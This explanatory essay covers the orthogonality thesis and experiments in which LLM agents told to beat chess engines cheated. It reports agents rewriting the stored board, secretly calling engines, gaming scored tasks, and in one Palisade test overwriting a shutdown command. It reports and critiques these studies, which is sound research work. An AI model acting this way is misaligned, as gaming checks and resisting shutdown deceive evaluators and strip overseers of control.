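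Suppose a machine's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible, and it predicts 1,000 wins. If it also adopted the goal of making games enjoyable for children, it would let some of them win, and it predicts that its total would fall to 700. It therefore rejects the new goal. The machine may understand why an adult lets a child win, but it judges results only by its number of wins, whereas the adult already cares about the child and so can prefer to lose.

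On this account, wider understanding gives the machine more ways to pursue its final goal but does not change that goal. As it learns about money, electricity and people, it may acquire instrumental goals involving all three, while its only final goal is still chess.

Like Omohundro, Häggström makes an exception for threats. In his example, a machine that wants paperclips gives up that goal because a more powerful machine threatens to smash it if it refuses, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees.

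He also answers the charge that the line between the thoughts is arbitrary. The improved AlphaGo can consider the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, but it may not be able to conclude that the statement is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the statement about promises is also false, because keeping the promise doesn't change the number of wins. An intelligent machine would therefore reject it.

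This answer works only if "better" has no meaning independent of the machine's goal, which anyone who believes in objective moral truths will deny. Häggström points out that such truths would change the machine's behaviour only if it could discover them and the discovery moved it to act. Without the second condition, it might learn that robbing banks is wrong and rob one anyway. He doubts that all these conditions hold, but concedes that most of his reply would fail if they did. He also admits some circularity. He had told a critic that a machine which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could not have had paperclips as its final goal, which assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

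Häggström starts with an agent that has one goal and judges everything by it. That assumption is especially doubtful for trained systems. Leela's network can calculate that a sacrifice wins and still choose a quiet move. A language model may have acquired many conflicting tendencies, and reflection could strengthen some at the expense of others. Häggström describes people in much the same way, saying that many of us lack a clear idea of what we ultimately want, so we try out different aims and are easily influenced. He thinks the superintelligent machines in his examples would not share this confusion, but he assumes their clarity, and nobody has shown that training would produce it.

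If the orthogonality thesis is true, there could be a brilliant machine that cares only about chess, another that cares about its opponents, and a third that is content to let anyone switch it off. But we cannot infer from the thesis which of these a given training method would produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible in theory and then use it to suggest that hostile AI is likely.

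Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, suggested that Häggström picture a system's goal as a point in the space of all possible goals. As the system reflects, the point may move until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if there is a single moral truth that every intelligent agent would discover and obey. Between these extremes, there may be a limited number of stable goals, each of which attracts systems that start near it. Designers would then need to find out whether winning at chess is one of them and, if not, where a system that began with that goal would end up.

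## What have general-purpose AI agents done when told to win at chess?

To test how language-model agents use their broad knowledge in chess, researchers usually tell an agent to beat a much stronger opponent and give it a command line as well as a way to move the pieces. Some agents play on and lose. Others interfere with the software that runs the game or get help from another program.

### Palisade's games against Stockfish

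Palisade Research, an organisation that studies and campaigns about the risks of AI, ran the best-known of these experiments. TIME reported that Palisade tested seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025. Four came from OpenAI (o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o), and the others were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) explains that each model played Black against Stockfish and entered its moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model could therefore also open files and start other programs. Its task was to win against "a powerful chess engine", and the instructions suggested that it look around first. They told it how to submit moves but did not forbid it from doing anything else. The model also had a scratchpad for its reasoning, which the researchers could read.

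None of the models could beat Stockfish by playing well. Without any hint from the researchers, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and R1 in 11%. The other five models never did so unprompted, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Only o1-preview won by cheating, in 6% of its games, or about one in six of its attempts.

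Some agents changed the stored position, some used a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, and some interfered with the opposing program. While losing one game, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then gave itself a dominant position, and its opponent resigned. Russell and Norvig had imagined a chess machine that reasoned this way, though theirs targeted the opponent and the audience as well as the computer.

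A later version of Palisade's paper included o3, a newer OpenAI model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games and R1 in 8%. Palisade's research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, had suggested to TIME that o1 and o3-mini never cheated because OpenAI had tightened their guardrails. If so, the improvement did not carry over to o3.

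### What should count as cheating?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discuss the chess study in a wider critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against people. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One of the ape researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

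Critics of Palisade's study accept that o3 often tried to rewrite the board, but they object to the study's definition of a hack. It also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that an agent might make one to confuse the engine. A weak player makes many unexpected moves by mistake. This matters more for R1, since even a few misclassified blunders would make up a large part of its 8% hacking rate.

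Summerfield and colleagues want such studies to include control conditions, to show how often the same behaviour occurs for ordinary reasons. For chess, researchers could have the agents play an opponent they can easily beat. The agents would still make odd-looking blunders, but they would have much less to gain by altering the board. If the rate of "hacks" hardly fell, most of the original ones were probably blunders.

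They also object to language that credits models with beliefs and desires. They compare a model, which can play many roles, to an actor. Seeing an actor's character lock up dissidents on stage tells us little about the actor. They regard a model's written reasoning as suggestive evidence but doubt that it fully reflects the process that produced the answer. On this view, o1-preview's remark about winning fairly doesn't establish that it had considered fairness and rejected it. The altered board is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

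Other critics focused on the instructions. One said that if told to "win" rather than "play", they would not assume they had to win by playing chess as well as they could. The wording did affect the results. According to Dataconomy's *These AI models would rather hack than play fair* (2025), the models tried to cheat less often when Palisade removed the suggestion to take a look around, and more often when the prompt called Stockfish powerful.

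A defender replied that the task had to be ambiguous, because specification gaming can happen only where the stated objective differs from what the designers intended. Palisade had also said in the first sentence of its summary that it instructed the models to win. This is a good defence of what the paper claimed, but the experiment does not show whether the agents would have disobeyed an owner who had clearly asked for an honest game.

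The reports disagree about the number of games. TIME describes hundreds of trials with each model, whereas joshgracie1's *AI Will Cheat to Win* gives hundreds of games across all seven models, including 122 for o1-preview. Even with only 122 games, a measured rate of 37% would be compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 46%, which is clearly different from zero.

The models also kept changing, which is a more serious difficulty. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told TIME that the figures were approximate because developers change their models without announcing it. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests, but Palisade left those results out after the rate fell. R1's service was also overloaded at the time, which gave it less time to think than o1-preview, and Volkov thought this probably lowered its success rate.

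Palisade was cautious about what the games meant. Its researchers wrote, as quoted by Morris, that "we are not there yet", referring to the film scenario in which an AI system takes over the world's infrastructure. They were more worried that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

### Buying a hint

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that Palisade's design makes an agent choose between honesty and achieving its goal, because an agent that plays fairly against Stockfish will lose. We can learn more about what the agent is aiming for by giving it an honest way to win and varying how demanding that is.

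Gerson and Aditya did this in a short research project with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They adapted Palisade's chess environment and added a simpler game, tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board with four in a row needed to win. In the simpler game, the agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a draw or a loss. It could ask for the best move at any time, but each hint reduced its score. It first read the program that ran the game, so it could notice the loopholes, and then lost a practice game, which showed it how strong its opponent was.

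As hints required more points, all three models gradually bought them less often and cheated more often. GPT-5 was the most likely to buy a hint for a given number of points, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat. The models almost never bought a hint for 11 points, which would have left a winner no better off than a loser. Gerson and Aditya describe this behavior as a kind of cost-benefit analysis.

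The agents might have been weighing the price of a hint against the risk that cheating would fail. Suppose one hint of price h is enough to win, and the agent thinks an attempt to cheat would succeed with probability q and otherwise lead to a loss.

buy the hint: 10 − h

try to cheat: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

The hint is the better choice when q is below 1 − h/11. If the hint deducts 1 point, an agent that cares only about its score should use the hint unless it is more than 91% sure that cheating would work. If the hint deducts 7 points, the agent should cheat when it is more than 36% sure.

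An agent with no objection to cheating could therefore still buy cheap hints because it doubted that cheating would work. But an agent that was sure it could cheat, and disliked cheating as much as losing 5 points, would also buy hints at 4 points and cheat at 6. The two would respond similarly to rising prices, though only the second has anything like a scruple. Making the loophole obviously reliable might distinguish them, because the first agent would then cheat at every price while the second would still buy cheap hints. Gerson and Aditya do not claim to have proved anything about the models' motives.

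The researchers found that agents cheated more after trying and failing, but telling them in advance that the game was hard did not always have the same effect. For each action in a few of o3's games, the researchers also reran the rest of the game twenty times from just before the action and twenty times from just after it. After trying to read the opponent's code, o3 was more likely to cheat, even though the attempt had failed and given it no useful information. GPT-5 did not show this effect.

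Three less capable models, o3-mini and two of OpenAI's open models, often bought the hint even when it cost as much as the win was worth. They rarely cheated, probably because they were worse at working out the hint's value rather than because they were more honest.

### One sentence in the prompt

In September 2026, a group called Goodhart Labs tried a variant of the chess test on newer models. The agent played White against Stockfish and scored only if it won. A chess engine somewhere on the computer would recommend a move on request. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games. This is milder than rewriting the board, since every move is legal and the game's record is accurate. But the agent had been told in the prompt that the test was of its own chess ability, and someone else's engine was choosing the moves.

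*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, changing only one sentence of the prompt. The original prompt said that the evaluators wanted to measure the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". The new version replaced this with its "chess ability with other players", though the opponent was still Stockfish. Each condition had twenty games.

| Agent | Used the engine, original prompt | Used the engine, changed prompt |
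|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

The samples are small, and zero cases in twenty games would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. But Astra's difference of 18 games against 3 is far too large to be luck. Phan and colleagues think the original sentence asks for something obviously impossible, so the agent can't tell what the evaluators expect of it. The sentence may also make the test sound like a contest between pieces of software, where it would be natural to use an engine.

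This supports the critics of Palisade's wording, at least for these two models. An agent with a strong goal of winning by any means should have used the engine about as often under either prompt, because the engine was equally useful and the opponent equally strong. Astra instead behaved as though it had inferred from the description of the test what help was acceptable. The wording does not explain everything, though, because Astra still used the engine in three games under the new prompt.

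echohive, a consultant's website, ran a smaller test with Astra. Three of ten agents used the engine when given a prompt like Goodhart Labs', and none of ten did when the prompt began with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that never mentioned engines. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the agreement had no effect. The individual games are more informative. All ten agents that received the agreement played to the end and lost. One of the three that used the engine announced that it had found a Stockfish service and would use it to check its moves, then consulted it 63 times and won. An agent that was trying to deceive its evaluators would hardly have told them.

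### Better positions and clearer rules

Phan and colleagues also built their own tests, in which agents can cheat at ten kinds of work. The context of each task makes clear that the agent should do the work itself. In the board games, the agent plays chess or Go against another model, starting from a favourable position. The opponent's settings reveal the address of an engine, and the agent is counted as cheating only if it calls the engine, not if it just notices the address. The last column of the table averages the scores for all ten kinds.

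| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average for ten kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Several of these agents cheated often in positions that were already good, even though an agent has most to gain from cheating in a lost position. They may have played too badly for a good position to help them much. Checking moves with an engine may also have become a habit, as using a calculator might be for someone who can add.

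DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine, although it cheated at most of the other kinds of work, so its chess record would have been a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Muse Spark cheated more at the games than it did on average. If each agent had a single level of honesty or desire to win, we would expect its results to vary less across kinds of work. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score may show only that an agent passed up the particular opportunities to cheat that they planted.

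The software around the model also affects how often it cheats. Most of the scores come from agents running in their own developers' software. When Phan and colleagues ran some of the models in a general-purpose program instead, Muse Spark's rate of cheating in the games rose from 50% to 94%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. Each score therefore describes a model together with the program it ran in.

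Phan and colleagues repeated the chess test with a reminder at the end of the prompt, either "Don't cheat!" or a request that the model submit its own work. Astra and Fable never called the engine with either reminder. Muse Spark still called it in 20% of games after being told not to cheat, and in 27% after being asked for its own work. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 87% and 73% of games, respectively. Ambiguous instructions therefore cannot fully explain the cheating by Gemini and Muse Spark.

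Agents cheated in 75% of the runs in which they wrote that someone might be checking their honesty, compared with 62% of the rest. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command. These results are a good reason not to treat an agent's written reasoning as a reliable guide to what it will do, whether the reasoning sounds honest or dishonest.

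### Does cheating spread from one task to another?

Ladish blamed the way developers now train these models. He told TIME that by rewarding models for solving difficult problems, "you train them to be relentless". o1-preview and R1, the two models that cheated without a hint, were among the first language models to learn to reason by large-scale trial and error with rewards. But o1 and o3-mini were also reasoning models, and Palisade never saw them cheat.

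An agent rewarded in training for exploiting one kind of task might try similar things elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models to exploit harmless tasks, then tested whether the habit spread to chess and to wishes unrelated to any game. A model that has learned to look for loopholes might look for one in chess too, because a chess game also has a result it can improve. That would show a wider habit, while a new wish unrelated to any score would be better evidence of a wider goal.

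Anthropic's late 2025 study was about reward hacking during training, in which a model uses exploits to earn reward. An agent that wins a training game by altering the board gets the same reward as one that wins by playing well, so training strengthens whichever method the agent used. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the developer may not notice until training is over.

Phan and colleagues cite research in which gaming did spread. In a 2024 study, rewarding language models for simple forms of gaming led some of them to tamper with their rewards. In a 2026 study, researchers deliberately trained agents on tasks with security holes, and the agents then attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to get a higher reward. The researchers designed these experiments to produce bad behaviour, so the results show that it can spread but not how often it does in ordinary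 training.

The AI Security Institute has since measured cheating in cybersecurity tasks where models had to find hidden strings of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, with 475 runs for GPT-5.4, which had the highest rate. The institute found no clear link between how able a model was and how often it cheated, and thought the details of a model's training mattered a great deal. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents which had left a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how its scorer worked.

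Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones on a matched set of four tasks, none of them board games. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of the ones they found. The first difference is partly a matter of ability, since an agent cannot act on a clue it never finds. The second could come from ability or training. The institute compared only fairly recent models, so its finding does not contradict this one.

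### A general system with a narrow task

If someone ran Stockfish on the same computers as these agents, it would only return moves, even with the game's files on the same disk. The agents had learned about files, servers and chess engines before anyone asked them to play chess.

The experiments show that this knowledge can affect an agent's behavior. The word "powerful" in Palisade's prompt made cheating more likely. Gerson and Aditya hid the opponent's code because an agent that read the name "Stockfish" might have been discouraged by what it already knew about Stockfish. Neither word would affect a classical engine's choice of move.

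The models that rewrote the board cheated because they were bad at chess compared with Stockfish and good at using computers.

Palisade's result does not refute the claim that a pure chess engine cannot pursue anything outside its search, because that claim was about a program built for chess. Palisade's agents were general systems given a chess task, much like the military drone in the Utrecht post that someone has taught to play. The results show how a system that can already write programs and manage files may use those abilities when someone asks it to win a game. They do not show a chess player developing new interests as its chess improves.

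An agent that alters the stored position has acted outside the game, but it does not necessarily have a goal beyond chess. It may be doing so only to get a win recorded, in which case changing the file is an instrumental goal that is useful only until the game ends. In the reports of these experiments, no agent tried to keep its computer running for later games or to collect resources it did not need for the current one.

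In a separate test described by Summerfield and colleagues, Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and, midway through, told them to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when Palisade had explicitly told them not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour disappeared when they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Palisade replied that the same wording had not eliminated the behaviour in every model it tried. Ladish later said that he and Nanda agreed that the main cause was something like a drive to complete the task, not a general wish to survive.

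This is closer to Omohundro's argument than the chess games are, because his robot also has no wish to survive and stays on only to win more games. But the maths test gave the models two conflicting instructions, and a model could have been unsure which to follow. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story. A model might be told to recommend one dessert and also be given information that another is better. If it wavered between them, nobody would take this as a sign of danger. In a closer test of Omohundro's prediction, an agent would have a long series of games to win, be told clearly that its owner may end the series at any time, and have some way to prevent this.
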